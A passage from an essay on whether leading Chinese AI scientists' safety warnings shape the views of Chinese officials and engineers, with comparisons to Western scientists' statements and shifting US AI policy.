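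- **The audience:** If leaders mainly want to reassure foreigners, diplomatic texts should contain the strongest warnings. Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 was mostly for domestic readers, since the regulator released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN a week later. One ChinaTalk contributor suspects that Xi's 2026 speech was meant largely for foreigners.
- **The drafts:** Earlier versions and records of meetings could show who proposed a passage and who resisted it. This would be the best evidence, but Chinese officials seldom publish such records.

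### The separate path to working scientists

Officials could accept all of Yao and Zeng's warnings even if most engineers did not. The evidence is mixed on whether only a small circle of elite scientists shares their concerns. Leading Chinese developers have published safety results for few of their models, but researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a higher median estimate of extinction risk than those with degrees from Europe or North America.

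Elite scientists can reach younger colleagues by training them. Yao created the Yao Class, a highly selective computer science programme at Tsinghua whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups, and he now heads the university's College of AI. Yet 80 percent of the Tsinghua and Peking University students whom Corvino and Li surveyed in 2024 thought AI would do more good than harm. Most had probably never taken a class with Yao, so a fairer test of his influence would compare his graduates with similar students from other programmes. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that frontier safety research is a newer field in China than in the United States, so such teaching may also need time to have an effect.

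Funding may affect how much safety research a laboratory does more than its leader's warnings do. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen have both run state-backed laboratories, and they express similar concerns about the dangers of AI. According to Logogram, Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has produced little safety research, while Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the largest and best safety research groups in China.

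Employers can change what engineers do without changing what the engineers believe. Seventeen Chinese companies have promised to test their models, in commitments that resemble those from the 2024 Seoul summit. They made the commitments through an alliance guided by the industry ministry. Singer and Sheehan think companies may have become more reluctant to depart from norms they believe the party favours. An engineer at DeepSeek who thinks the danger far-fetched might therefore still test for dangerous abilities, because foreign scientists influenced Chinese experts, who influenced a ministry, which influenced the company.

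Lectures by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo reach people outside their institutions, and Logogram considers these lectures among the most authoritative Chinese views the interested public hears. But younger researchers also follow English-language debates on X. Duff found that AI Era, an influential WeChat account, summarised an essay by Amodei one day after he published it. If Chinese engineers become worried about catastrophic risk, they may have learned as much from American companies as from Yao.

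### The same tests in the West

Western governments also acted after scientists spoke. The extinction statement appeared in May 2023, and Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes six months later. This sequence is no stronger evidence of influence than the Chinese one, because Western officials had also seen ChatGPT and could have been reacting to it.

American policy then changed without a matching change among scientists. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President Vance said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Whatever influence eminent scientists had in 2023, they had evidently not secured lasting government support.

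Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell continued to issue warnings after the reversal. They signed both the Red Lines appeal and the superintelligence statement later that year, although the administration in Washington was unsympathetic. Chinese officials have not turned against warnings about loss of control in the same way, so nobody can yet know whether Yao and Zeng would keep issuing them if the government wanted them to stop.

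The two governments reacted alike to the idea of slowing AI down. On 14 September 2026, the day of Guo's remark, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Many American scientists and executives had called for a slowdown, so Trump's position did not show what they thought, and Guo's position is no better evidence of what Chinese scientists think.

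Eminent Western signatories are not typical of their profession either, as Yann LeCun's dissent and the AI Impacts survey answers on slowing down show. If Yao's warnings are poor evidence of what Chinese engineers think because he is unrepresentative, the same is true of Hinton's warnings and American engineers. But there is no known Chinese equivalent of the July 2026 appeal by employees of American frontier companies. Chinese engineers may be less worried, or they may have fewer safe ways to say so. In the United States, as Lawfare points out, courts, journalists, civil society groups and local communities also help to shape AI policy, so worried researchers can seek support outside the government.
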